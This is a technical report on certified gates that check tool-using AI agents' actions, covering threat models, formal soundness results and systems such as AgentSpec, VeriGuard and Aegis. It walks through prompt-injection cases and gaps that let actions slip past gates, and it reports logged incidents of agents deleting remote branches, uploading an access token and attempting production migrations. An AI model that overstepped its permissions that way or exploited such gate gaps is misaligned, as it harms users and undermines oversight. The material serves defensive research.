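# Certified worst-case guarantees for gating the actions of tool-using AI agents, and the threat models they cover

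## Action gates and what a certificate promises

In this report, an AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that let it query a database, send an email, move money or deploy software. Because such a system acts as well as writes, developers increasingly place a gate between the model and the tools. The gate checks each proposed action before it runs and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. Most gates judge the situation as it appears at that moment. A certified gate allows an action only when it can show that the action would still be permitted if the information behind it were wrong by a stated amount. Research on certified gates is recent, much of it in preprints from 2025 and 2026, and it borrows from older fields (access control, runtime monitoring of programs, the robustness of image classifiers) in which "guarantee" means different things.

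### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model reasons about the task, emits a structured request for a tool, receives the tool's output, and continues from there. The model only produces text, so the surrounding software, usually called the harness, carries out the request. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026), which attempts to certify decisions inside this loop, uses the example of a payments agent that asks for a risk assessment. The agent gets back a record, the tool return, with two fields: the source is credit_check and the risk score is 0.46. It then proposes approve_transaction. Policy permits approval when a credit check gives a score of up to 0.60, so the payment appears to be allowed. If the score had come from a sanctions screen, the limit would be 0.52.

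Each return feeds the next decision, so an error in a record can become an effect in the world. Agents are poor at noticing such errors. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) took 25 tasks from each of two agent benchmarks, one covering banking, consulting and legal work and the other covering tool use across software applications. They altered one input at a time by removing something, adding something irrelevant or inserting something false. The input was one of four kinds: the user's request, the written procedure, the context carried over from earlier, or the description of a tool. A second language model checked that each task remained solvable. All ten models they tested did worse, and average scores fell by 21.8% on the professional tasks and 26.4% on the software tasks. The size of the drop varied widely on the professional tasks, from 2.5% for Kimi-K3 to 46.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

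They then read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved the clean version of a task and failed the spoiled one. In 27 of them, the model never mentioned that anything might be wrong. The most common error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it through to the result. The study measured task scores, not unsafe actions, and used small task sets and a single harness. The audited runs also all come from the model whose score on the professional tasks fell by the largest percentage. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on the agent itself to catch a bad record.

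Agents have also overstepped on real systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 account of the gate in the company's coding agent, describes logged incidents of agents deleting remote git branches, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal compute cluster, and attempting migrations against a production database.

### Where the gate sits and what it reads

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 primary sources, places the authorisation decision at the moment of the tool call. A credential issued at the start of a session shows that the agent may use the payments system, but not that a particular payment falls within what the user delegated. The review invokes the principle of complete mediation, which requires every route to an effect to pass through the check. The payments agent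 makes two calls, one to fetch the risk record and one to approve the transaction, so a gate on the approval can in principle use the record. Whether it should is a design choice, because tool returns can also carry prompt injections, which are text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction.

Designers have settled this in different ways. The classifier in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out tool outputs and the agent's own prose so that text planted in a web page and persuasive arguments from the agent cannot reach the classifier directly. In return, Anthropic accepts that if the user never named a job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up. In the payments example, such a gate would receive the proposal to approve but not the 0.46 score, so it could not apply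 a score limit.

The approver in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) is a language model that reads truncated tool outputs, along with the raw command and a report of the command's effects. Its prompt tells it to treat all of this as evidence and to follow no instructions found there. This keeps the information, but the protection then depends on the model following its prompt. Delattre and colleagues instead separate each tool output into free text and typed fields, which are validated labels and numbers, and their gate reads only the fields. This works for payments, where the policy needs only the fields, but less well for emails. Whether an email contains personal data depends on its text, and Ray (2026) observes in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a gate can only rely on a fallible judge to decide that.

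*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) sets out a specification from the vendor APort Technologies in which a gate returns one of three verdicts, ALLOW, DENY or ESCALATE. The gate denies a call if the agent's credential is inactive or does not cover that kind of action, if no policy exists for the action, or if a rule in the policy forbids the call's parameters. Otherwise, it escalates the call if the credential requires human approval and allows it if not. The reference version does not yet implement ESCALATE. Claude Code likewise has deny, ask and allow rules, according to Anthropic's documentation, and applies the deny rules first. Delattre and colleagues send whatever their gate cannot certify to human review.

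Sending a case to a person is only as safe as that person is attentive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each tester's permission prompts. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the company's own study of a product it wanted to promote, and the testers were not working on code they cared about. Even so, a gate that escalates most of its cases probably provides less safety than one would expect from its verdicts.

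### Accuracy on observed inputs

Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. In an outside evaluation by the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the gate switched on. In other tests, the March version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Anthropic had collected from real sessions, and a later, hardened version missed 7% of the synthetic attacks that the safety company Apollo Research wrote to find its weak points. Anthropic concedes that the system "does not eliminate risk".

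So the miss rate depends on the choice of cases, which an adversary controls. Even zero failures in 720 independent trials would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about 0.4%, and these trials were 72 scenarios run ten times each, which is weaker evidence than 720 separate scenarios.

Adding test cases would not close the gap, because an ordinary test set scores a gate on the input that the gate observed. In the risk record example, suppose the credit_check label is stale, the score really came from the sanctions screen, and a fresh reading would give 0.55. Policy then forbids the payment, since 0.55 exceeds 0.52. A gate that correctly applies the written policy to the observed record will still allow the payment, and that answer will be marked correct on a test set of observed records, so a gate can score 100% and fail on every case of this kind.

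This sort of check is pointwise, meaning it evaluates only the observed input. An alternative is to set a perturbation budget, which limits how far the true input may be from the observed one. The policy must then permit the action for every input within that limit. Delattre and colleagues use a budget that allows one wrong label and a drift of at most 0.10 in the score, so the true record could be a sanctions screen with a score of 0.56. Their gate therefore does not approve the payment and sends it to a reviewer.

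The approach comes from image classification, where changes too small for a person to see can flip a classifier's answer. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter added random noise to many copies of an image and took the classifier's majority label. They showed that one can then prove, with a stated confidence, that no change to the image below a computable size alters that label.

### Four kinds of promise

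Researchers in agent security use words like "certified" and "guaranteed" for at least four different claims, which differ in what they quantify over.

- For every input in a neighbourhood: if the gate allows action *a* on return *z*, then the policy permits *a* at every return *z′* within the budget of *z*.
- With stated confidence over the gate's own random sampling: with probability at least 1 − α over the noise that the gate itself draws, the statement it issues about the whole neighbourhood is true.
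- On average over a distribution of cases: the probability that the gate lets a violation through is at most α, averaged over the calibration cases and a new violating case.
- For any untrusted text: whatever the text contains, the gate returns the same verdict on the same record and action, because it never reads the text.

The confidence level of a sampling certificate applies to a single decision. At α = 0.001, a gate that issues 10,000 certificates could be wrong on ten of them and still meet its guarantee. Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that the per-decision figure for their own sampling gate does not apply to a whole deployment.

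An average promise can hold even if one kind of record fails every time, provided that kind is rare. It also needs exchangeability, the assumption that calibration cases and deployment cases could be swapped without changing their joint distribution, and an attacker who adapts to the gate has every reason to break that assumption. Ray, who derives a promise of this kind, points out that a gate can satisfy it by blocking everything. Blocking everything also satisfies the neighbourhood promise. A guarantee met this way is vacuous, so a buyer learns little from a certificate unless it comes with the share of permitted actions that still go through.

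The promise about text is the broadest in one respect, because it holds whatever an attacker writes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states as a theorem that if the checker is deterministic, contains no language model and sees every action, then no sequence of model outputs can execute an action that the checker denies. The paper calls this "an authorization guarantee, not a behavioral guarantee". Text can still change what the agent proposes. A hostile note on an invoice could not alter the verdict on this transaction, but it might lead the agent to propose a different payment that the policy also permits.

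How much hangs on the difference between "every" and "almost every" is easiest to see in a definition from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*. They study agents whose own network has changed slightly, through pruning, lower numerical precision or added noise, so the perturbation acts on the model and not on its inputs. The logic carries over. Write ξ for a perturbation of size at most δ, J(ξ) for the performance of the perturbed agent, and J̄ for the average of J(ξ) when ξ comes from a distribution ν. The agent is uniformly robust if

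J(ξ) ≥ J̄ − ε for every ξ of size at most δ,

and probabilistically robust if

Pr_{ξ∼ν}[ J(ξ) ≥ J̄ − ε ] ≥ 1 − β.

Wang and colleagues find the uniform version too restrictive in practice and aim for the probabilistic one. That seems right for rounding errors, since nobody chooses them. But an adversary who can choose ξ will choose one from the exempt fraction β, so that fraction's small probability under ν offers no protection. The stale label in the payments example falls between these cases, because a cache fault is not malicious but a fraudster who learns about it can time a request to exploit it.

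### What a threat model has to state

A quantifier such as "every input within the budget" is meaningful only if a threat model defines what the budget covers. The threat model must state what the adversary (or chance) controls, to what extent, and at what point in the process. It must also identify the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Two of the proposals above specify these as follows.

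| | Delattre and colleagues | Uchibeke |
|---|---|---|
| What may be hostile or wrong | Free text beside the record; one label; the numbers | Text in the agent's context; a sub-agent; the holder of a valid credential; the parameters of a permitted call |
| By how much | Text: no limit. Labels: one change. Numbers: a distance of 0.10 | No numerical limit |
| At what point | After the tool has returned, before the action runs | Before the tool call runs |
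| What is trusted | The code that builds and validates the record; the freshness check; complete mediation | The framework that invokes the gate; the policy engine; the signing keys |
| What is left out | Invented identities, compromised endpoints, errors beyond the budget | Side effects of permitted actions, attacks in content, a compromised runtime, kernel exploits |

Uchibeke's attacker may steal a credential or take over a sub-agent, and the rules still enforce the declared limits on the resulting call, such as a maximum amount per transaction. That threat model does not include a well-formed but wrong risk score, which is the only threat the neighbourhood certificate addresses. Anthropic instead sorts threats by cause: an overeager agent, an honest mistake, an injection, or a model with its own goals. This helps in deciding what to block, but it does not bound the size of any of the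 four threats, so the classifier comes with measured miss rates and no certificate.

The budget also assumes that real errors stay within 0.10, which no proof inside the gate can guarantee. Validation and freshness checks have to enforce that limit. If they fail, the certificate is still mathematically correct but no longer applies. An attacker who can overwrite a true score of 0.90 with 0.10 gets the payment approved without violating the certificate.

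## How a per-action authorisation check is formalised

Delattre and colleagues write the payments rule as a policy predicate, Safe(z, a), which equals 1 if the policy permits action *a* given the tool return *z*, and 0 otherwise. The return is a pair, z = (s, x), in which *s* holds the labels, such as the source of a score, and *x* holds the numbers. For a = approve_transaction, the limits in the payments example become

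Safe((credit_check, x), a) = 1 if and only if x ≤ 0.60,

Safe((sanctions_screen, x), a) = 1 if and only if x ≤ 0.52.

The predicate includes the action because, for the same record, a payment may be forbidden while another step, such as sending the case to manual review, is permitted. The predicate has no argument for who requested the payment or why. A score limit does not need that information, but many other rules do.

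### The context of an action

In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) judge an action against its execution context, the broader definition that Delattre and colleagues build on. The context has six parts: the user's prompt, the trajectory of earlier actions and observations, the agent's memory, the state of the outside systems, the set of authenticated sources, and a permission graph that records which sources may access or influence which others. The same call to delete the same file can therefore be routine cleanup in one context and destruction of data in another.

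To turn this into a test, Siu and colleagues define five oracle functions. In theoretical work, an oracle is a black box that always answers correctly. Each function specifies what a check would need to find out, and is well defined even if nobody can build it perfectly.

- H_p takes the user's prompt and returns its objective, o₀.
- H_Tr takes the trajectory so far and returns 1 if it serves o₀.
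- H_a takes the proposed action, with the trajectory as background, and returns 1 if the action serves o₀.
- I returns the inputs that acted as instructions for the action. These may be the prompt, a memory record or a tool output.
- L returns the sources from which an input came.

Four security properties follow. Task alignment requires that o₀ be an objective the agent may pursue and that H_Tr = 1. Action alignment requires H_a = 1. Source authorisation requires an authenticated source for every instruction behind the action. Data isolation requires the permission graph to allow a flow from every source of the data in the call to every destination.

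The table applies the four properties to the same action in two contexts. In both, an agent proposes to email a company's customer list to a business partner. The second context adapts an example from Siu and colleagues, in which a malicious message tells a summarising agent to send customer data to an attacker.

| Property | The user asked for the list to be sent, and the partner has clearance | The user asked for a summary of the inbox, the partner's clearance has lapsed, and an email from the partner asks for the list |
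|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | Holds | Holds, because the agent has so far only read emails |
| Action alignment | Holds | Fails, because sending the list does not help to summarise the inbox |
| Source authorisation | Holds, because the instruction came from the user | Fails, because the instruction came from an outside sender |
| Data isolation | Holds | Fails, because the graph no longer allows this flow |

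Siu and colleagues define an indirect prompt injection as a failure of both source authorisation and action alignment, so the second context qualifies. An older definition covers any instruction from an external source that leads the agent to a different task. Siu and colleagues object that detectors built on such definitions cannot distinguish a recipe's "bake at 350°F" from a request to email out all the data.

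Their combined formula is flawed, however, because source authorisation never blocks an action on its own. The formula allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the action serves the user's objective, so that users can tell an agent to follow a recipe from a website. But action alignment already requires H_a = 1, and whenever that holds, the exception applies too. In another of their examples, a user asks for dinner ingredients, and the recipe page contains the text "use payment method ending in 9876". Siu and colleagues class the resulting purchase as a violation of source authorisation even though it serves the objective, but the combined formula would allow it unless the permission graph forbade the flow. To stop such cases, a designer has to apply the stricter stand-alone definition or have H_a judge each argument of the call separately.

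*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) maps the same four properties to authorisation questions from classical systems security and proposes them as the basis for benchmarks. Real gates can only approximate the oracles. The function I is probably the hardest to approximate, because a language model processes prompt, memory and tool outputs together and keeps no record of which part it followed. Systems that track the origin of every value come closer to implementing L, but many designs use another language model to approximate the oracles.

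Ray tested whether such a judge uses the source of an instruction. He took the final tool call from 123 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and built two versions of each. The action and the instruction were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge that reads only the action cannot tell the two apart, so it scores 0.5 by construction. Given the context, a model with 0.5 billion parameters also scored 0.500, one with 3 billion scored 0.561, and one with 7 billion scored 0.967. The test covers only small models and a single cue, but it shows that a judge may not use the context it is given.

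### Soundness and transparency

Some rules depend on what the agent has already done. Ray's running example is an assistant that can send emails and transfer money under three policies:

- P1: never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- P2: never let the total transferred to any one recipient in a day exceed a cap.
- P3: after the user revokes access, send nothing further.

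A gate for P2 has to keep track of past transfers, so Ray gives his gate three inputs: the history of actions that have taken effect, the proposed action, and the answers to semantic questions such as whether a message contains personal data. The gate then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another.

Ray requires such a gate to be sound and transparent. A gate is sound if the sequence of actions that take effect never breaks the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it lets every proposed action through unchanged whenever the agent's proposals already comply. Suppose the cap is 500 and the agent proposes transfers of 300, 150 and 100 to the same person. A sound gate allows the first two and blocks the third, which would bring the total to 550. The recorded total stays at 450, so a later transfer of 50 can still go through. If the agent had proposed only the first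 two transfers, a transparent gate would have had to allow both.

A gate that blocks everything is sound but not transparent, so the second condition excludes vacuous guarantees. A certified gate can also fail this condition. The gate that Delattre and colleagues propose refuses the payment with an observed score of 0.46, although the written policy permits it on that record, so the gate is not transparent with respect to the policy at the observed record. It can be transparent only with respect to a stricter policy that permits an action if it is safe at every return within the budget. A buyer who compares two gates therefore needs to ask which policy each vendor used to count false blocks.

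The two papers also define soundness differently. Ray's definition covers whole sequences of actions but assumes the gate's inputs are correct. Delattre and colleagues consider one decision at a time and allow for errors in the record.

### Which policies a gate can enforce

Ray proves that a gate can be both sound and transparent only for policies that are safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point and nothing the agent does afterwards can repair it. P2 is an example, because the transfer that takes the total over the cap violates it.

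The theorem concerns deterministic gates with a particular kind of memory. They have a finite set of internal states, a fixed number of registers that can each store a data value, and a counter for each key, such as each recipient. Such a gate can enforce a policy, given correct answers to the semantic questions, if and only if the policy is a safety property and this memory is enough to recognise when a violation occurs. (Ray sets aside policies that no sequence of actions satisfies.)

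One direction of the proof constructs a gate that tracks the sequence of executed actions and blocks any action that would complete a violation. No violation can then take effect, and the gate never blocks a compliant agent.

For the other direction, suppose a policy is not a safety property. Then some infinite sequence of actions violates it, even though every finite beginning of that sequence could still continue into a compliant one. If the agent proposes this sequence one action at a time, a transparent gate has to allow each action, because the sequence up to and including that action could still become compliant. The gate therefore allows the whole violating sequence, so it is not sound.

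A gate cannot detect a violation of the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" at any point, because however long the agent has gone without confirming a payment, it could still do so at the next step. Yet the gate has to decide as soon as the agent proposes the payment. Blocking it may obstruct an agent that was going to confirm, while allowing it may let the money be sent without a confirmation ever following.

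An older kind of monitor, the edit automaton, can enforce this rule by holding the payment back and releasing it when the confirmation arrives. Ray's gate cannot do this because it must decide on each action as the agent proposes it, and an allowed action cannot be undone. Letting the gate substitute actions or make random choices does not let it enforce any additional policies. Ray does not prove an equivalent result for escalation to a fallible person.

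A designer can often replace such a rule with an enforceable one. "No second payment until the agent has confirmed the first" is a safety property, because making a second payment too early is what violates it. The agent could still leave one payment unconfirmed, but no more than one.

The condition about correct answers matters most for P1. Unlike P2 and P3, P1 needs a judge to detect personal data, and because such a judge can make mistakes, guarantees for it are statistical.

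### Checking the rules before deployment

A set of rules that can never block anything usually contains a mistake, so a tool that warns about such sets would help people who write rules for a gate. Ray proves that no tool can do this for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, and Ray converts a program into a policy that can block an action if and only if the program eventually halts. A tool that could always tell whether a policy can block anything would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

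Enforcing such a policy is still straightforward, because the gate only has to update the counters once per action. But there is no general way to predict from the rules alone whether the gate will ever block an action.

The question becomes decidable under three restrictions. Counters may only go up. Each counter may be compared only with fixed numbers and never with another counter. Counters that belong to one recipient may not affect those of another. These restrictions allow two simplifications:

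- Once a counter has passed its cap, its value no longer matters. For a cap of 500 in whole units, the tool needs to consider only 502 cases: the values 0 to 500, and "over".
- Since recipients do not affect each other, some recipient can exceed the cap only if a single recipient could do so alone. The tool therefore needs to examine just one.

Ray shows that the remaining search is in PSPACE, so its memory use grows only polynomially with the size of the rule set, though its running time may grow exponentially. The permitted rules include P2, P3, spending quotas, rate limits and "authenticate before access". Daily caps need no reset because each recipient has a separate counter for each day, but the clock that assigns the day then becomes part of the trusted computing base. A cap on transfers net of refunds would fall outside the fragment because its counter has to go down. A rule that one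 supplier must never receive more than another would also fall outside it.

These proofs appear in a single-author preprint. An accompanying script checks parts of the decidability argument on traces of up to five actions. Ray describes the script as a regression check, not a mechanised proof.

### Facts that arrive after the request

Ray's results assume that the gate has the information its policy needs. When the policy depends on a tool return, a gate that does not read the return lacks that information, and better reasoning cannot replace it.

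Delattre and colleagues prove that a rule that never reads the return cannot always be right when an action's safety depends on that return. Suppose an action is safe given one return, z₀, and unsafe given another, z₁. Consider two runs that differ only in the return, with the same request, earlier transcript and proposed call. The rule receives identical inputs in both runs, so it has to give the same answer. If it allows the action, it is wrong in the run with z₁, and if it blocks the action, it is wrong in the run with z₀. Randomising does not help, because a rule that allows the action with probability q errs with probability q in the run with z₁ and 1 − q in the run with z₀, and the two always add up to one.

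A simulation measured how often the correct decision depends on the return, using 10,000 matched pairs of cases in each of three domains (finance, site reliability engineering and operations). The two cases in a pair share the same domain, action and record format. The correct decision depended on the return in 42.5–45.6% of pairs. A rule that cannot tell the two cases apart must get one of them wrong in each such pair, so its error rate is at least half that share, or about 21–23%. Always giving the more common answer was wrong in 31.6–34.0% of cases. A model trained on the information available before the return did little better, at 28–33%, while a gate that read the return was wrong in 0.4–0.7%.

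The proof implies a gap between the two gates, but its size depends on how the researchers generated the cases, as they acknowledge. A company whose rules rarely depend on returned values would see a much smaller gap. The 0.4–0.7% figure measures accuracy on the observed return, so it excludes cases in which the record itself is slightly wrong.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, extend the point about timing into a design for the whole system. In their example, a caregiver tells a care robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting. Before the robot observes anything, the first layer can check its plan against the instruction and the house rules, and can reject a plan that leaves out the water. Only later does sensor data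 show that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, and a second layer then blocks that visit and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. A third layer checks that the robot moves safely, which is possible only while it is moving.

Each of the three layers has a contract with an assumption and a guarantee, and each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then all three hold together with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2, however their failures are related. With probabilities of 0.99 each, this lower bound is 0.97. With 0.6 each, it is negative and therefore uninformative. Bensalem and colleagues list as an open problem how to estimate these probabilities from real traces, whose steps are not independent.

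Bensalem and colleagues argue that a single layer is "categorically insufficient". Their argument establishes that some checks have to wait for information, but not that the checks must be separate components. They allow that one component could reproduce the three stages internally. For the payments agent, a gate that runs just before the approval can read both the user's mandate and the risk record, so it can decide both questions at once. Earlier checks would mainly avoid wasted work. The case for separate layers is stronger for a robot, because it keeps moving after it receives permission.

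### How existing systems write and run the check

The systems AgentSpec, VeriGuard and Aegis check an agent's actions before they run. They differ in who writes the rules and how much context the rules can use.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduce a small language in which a person writes each rule as a trigger, a condition and a response. Their example concerns a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the agent might one day pick a different Bob. The rule reads:

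```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent is about to make a transfer, AgentSpec evaluates the condition. If the recipient is not a family member (the exclamation mark means "not"), the agent pauses and asks the user to confirm. Other possible responses are to stop, run a preset action, or have the language model re-examine its plan. The deployer supplies the function is_to_family_member as ordinary code, and the rule is only as reliable as that function. If an out-of-date contact list marks the wrong Bob as family, the transfer goes ahead without the user being asked to confirm.

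In AgentSpec's tests, hand-written rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe code executions and every hazardous action in the household-robot tasks, and kept simulated cars within traffic law in every scenario, with a delay of milliseconds. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model did less well. On the robot tasks, 95.56% of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards. They prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. Ray counts AgentSpec among the gates his theorem describes, provided its condition functions return correct answers.

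In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy from a plain-language request, such as a ban on emailing addresses outside the company. The model produces a Python function that allows or denies an action, along with the function's preconditions and postconditions. The system resolves ambiguities in the request by asking the user or choosing a plausible reading, and then tests the function. Finally, the program verifier Nagini tries to prove that whenever the preconditions hold at the start, the postconditions hold at the end. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises the code.

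The proof covers only the function itself. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the model may write conditions that do not match what the user meant, so a person has to check them. At run time, another call to a language model reads the agent's text and extracts the arguments, such as the list of recipients. If it misses a recipient, the verified function's result is correct for the extracted list but may be wrong for the actual action.

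The experiments do not show that the proof is what stops attacks. On Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on tool-using agents, VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate to zero with all four underlying models. So did a baseline that gave a language model the same input and asked whether the action complied, with no generated code and no proof. Agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard (57.1–85.1%, depending on the model) than with the baseline (40.2–68.3%). When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached zero before the verification step, so any benefit from verification in stopping attacks would have to come on inputs that the benchmark does not contain.

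They also compared responses to a violation, and the results illustrate the trade-off between soundness and transparency. Ending the whole task stopped every attack, but no task succeeded. When the agent was told about the violation and asked for a new plan, 62.1% of tasks succeeded, but so did 11.9% of attacks. Also blocking the offending tool call stopped every attack and raised task success to 63.3%.

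The third system, Aegis, examines the least information. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that intercepts each tool call before it runs. The firewall extracts all text from the call's arguments, up to 32 levels of nesting deep, and compares it with 22 patterns for known dangers, such as database commands hidden in a query or paths to password files. It then checks the call against policies written as JSON Schema, a standard format for describing what structured data may contain. The verdict is allow, block or pending, and a pending call waits up to five minutes for a person to decide.

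Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in Yuan and colleagues' test suite and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries that used the word OR, which also appears in a common attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. The attacks were selected from documented techniques, which pattern matching catches best, and Yuan and colleagues note that new variants may get through. Calls that bypass the intercepted software are outside the threat model, so the guarantee depends on complete mediation.

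Aegis inspects only the arguments of the proposed call, so the proof about unread returns applies to it directly. Aegis could enforce the 0.60 limit on payments only if the agent copied the risk score into the approval call, and the agent might copy it wrongly. AgentSpec and VeriGuard can use the agent's current state, including earlier tool returns, so they could apply the limit.

AgentSpec, VeriGuard and Aegis all evaluate the action and data as observed. Delattre and colleagues infer this for AgentSpec and VeriGuard from their published descriptions, and it follows for Aegis from how its pipeline works. An AgentSpec rule or a VeriGuard function that correctly implements the written policy would therefore approve the payment with the stale label.

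Rule languages can express these safety margins. To allow for one wrong label and a drift of 0.10, an author could subtract the drift from the stricter limit and write a rule that sends any payment scoring above 0.42 to a person. In this example, that rule makes the same decisions as the certified gate. But working out safe thresholds by hand becomes error-prone with a dozen labels, several numerical fields and limits that depend on both. Where the policy exists only as a trained model, there is no written limit to subtract from.

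## Certifying an action over a neighbourhood of tool returns

Working out safety margins by hand means asking, for every rule, whether the policy would still permit the action if the record were slightly wrong. Delattre and colleagues turn that question into one definition that applies to any policy predicate. A gate can also apply the definition to a trained model that stands in for the policy, but the certificate then covers the model and not the policy.

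### The neighbourhood and the decision rule

The definition needs two limits. The label budget *d* is the number of labels in the record that may be wrong, and the numerical budget ε is the distance by which the numbers may be off. For a return z = (s, x), with labels *s* and numbers *x*, the neighbourhood is

B(s, x) = { (s′, x′) : D(s, s′) ≤ d and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }.

Here D counts the labels that differ, and ‖x′ − x‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. With a single number, it is just the difference between the two values. The ideal gate follows the rule

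Allow(s, x, a) = 1 if and only if Safe((s′, x′), a) = 1 for every (s′, x′) in B(s, x).

A gate that cannot decide this exactly may refuse more often than the rule requires, and it remains sound as long as it never allows an action the rule would refuse.

In the payments example, d = 1 and ε = 0.10. A record of a credit check with a score of 0.46 therefore stands for every credit check and every sanctions screen with a score between 0.36 and 0.56.

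The neighbourhood splits into branches, one for each admissible combination of labels, and every branch contains the same range of numbers. Labels take finitely many values, so the gate can list the branches. A record with three labels that can each take four values has 10 branches at d = 1, 37 at d = 2 and 64 at d = 3. In Delattre and colleagues' tests, records had 8 to 18 branches at d = 1. Each branch contains infinitely many possible numbers, so the gate needs a mathematical argument to cover them, such as an exact calculation, a proven margin or a statistical bound from random sampling. The gate allows the action only if every branch passes.

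Access control has a precedent for judging a request by several possible inputs. The policy language *PTaCL* (2011) deals with users who withhold an attribute hoping to escape a rule. When an attribute is missing, evaluation returns the set of all decisions that might have resulted if it had been available, which is a single decision when nothing is missing. A neighbourhood similarly treats an attribute that is present as partly unknown. This only works with a budget that limits how far values can change, because if every label and number could be anything, almost every set of possible decisions would include a refusal.

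### What the budget models

A record that has passed the validation and freshness checks may still have the wrong source label or slightly old numbers. The software between the tool and the agent can cause both problems. An adapter may attach one tool's label to another tool's output, or a cache may keep an old label after the source has changed. After a data format changes, two systems may apply different sets of rules to the same record.

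Delattre and colleagues give the example of an infrastructure agent deploying software. Its record comes from four chained steps: a comparison of configurations, a policy scan, a cost estimate and a risk score. A stale cache could label a production deployment as staging, while the processor limit and the estimated cost stay close to their true values because other checks constrain them. The agent would then deploy to production under the looser staging limits.

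Records can also become outdated between when an agent reads them and when it acts, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. They judged by hand that 56 contained a possible gap, because a later call relied on something an earlier call had read. These are opportunities for failure, and the tasks come from a benchmark rather than real use. In the Slack tasks, about 1.7 seconds passed between two such calls, and merging the calls into one tool reduced this to 0.07 seconds.

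Merging calls shortens the gap between the check and the use, and certifying over a neighbourhood covers small changes during that gap. The two can be combined, since a shorter gap may justify a smaller ε. Large changes, such as an attacker replacing a whole file, usually exceed ε.

### Why separate certificates do not combine

A developer might hope to replace the joint check with two simpler ones. The numbers-only check keeps the labels fixed and requires

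Safe((s, x′), a) = 1 for every x′ within ε of x.

The labels-only check keeps the numbers fixed and requires

Safe((s′, x), a) = 1 for every s′ within d changes of s.

Delattre and colleagues prove that an action can pass both checks and still be unsafe within the budget. The credit check with a score of 0.46 is one such case, which is enough to prove the claim.

- The numbers-only check raises the score to 0.46 + 0.10 = 0.56. The source is still a credit check, so the limit is 0.60 and the payment passes.
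- The labels-only check changes the source to a sanctions screen. The score is still 0.46 and the limit is 0.52, so the payment passes.
- The joint check makes both changes. The score is 0.56 and the limit is 0.52, so the payment fails.

A case like this is a joint-gap witness. To find all of them for the payments policy, write *q* for the looser limit and Δ for the amount by which the other source is stricter. A score *x* with the looser label is a witness if three conditions hold:

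- it passes the numbers-only check, so x ≤ q − ε;
- it passes the labels-only check, so x ≤ q − Δ;
- it fails the joint check, so x + ε > q − Δ, which means x > q − Δ − ε.

Together they give the interval

q − Δ − ε < x ≤ min(q − ε, q − Δ).

The interval's length is Δ if the numbers-only check sets the upper end and ε if the labels-only check does, so it equals min(Δ, ε). With q = 0.60, Δ = 0.08 and ε = 0.10, the interval is (0.42, 0.50] and its length is 0.08. The table shows what happens on either side of this interval for a record labelled credit_check.

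| Observed score | Written policy on the observed record | Numbers only | Labels only | Joint check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | Permits | Passes | Passes | Passes, since 0.52 does not exceed 0.52 |
| 0.46 | Permits | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 0.50 | Permits | Passes, since 0.60 does not exceed 0.60 | Passes | Fails |
| 0.51 | Permits | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 0.55 | Permits | Fails | Fails | Fails |

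Under the theorem, separate checks can fail, but they do not always fail. If both sources have the same limit, Δ = 0 and there are no witnesses. Separate checks also suffice when the policy only combines a rule about labels with a rule about numbers, such as "the source must be on the approved list, and the score must not exceed 0.60". The labels-only check then establishes the source rule for every admissible label, and the numbers-only check establishes the score rule for every admissible score, so every combination is safe. The problem arises when a label changes the limit that applies to a number. Even then, the payments policy has witnesses only among records with the looser label, because the numbers-only check already uses the stricter limit for a record labelled sanctions_screen.

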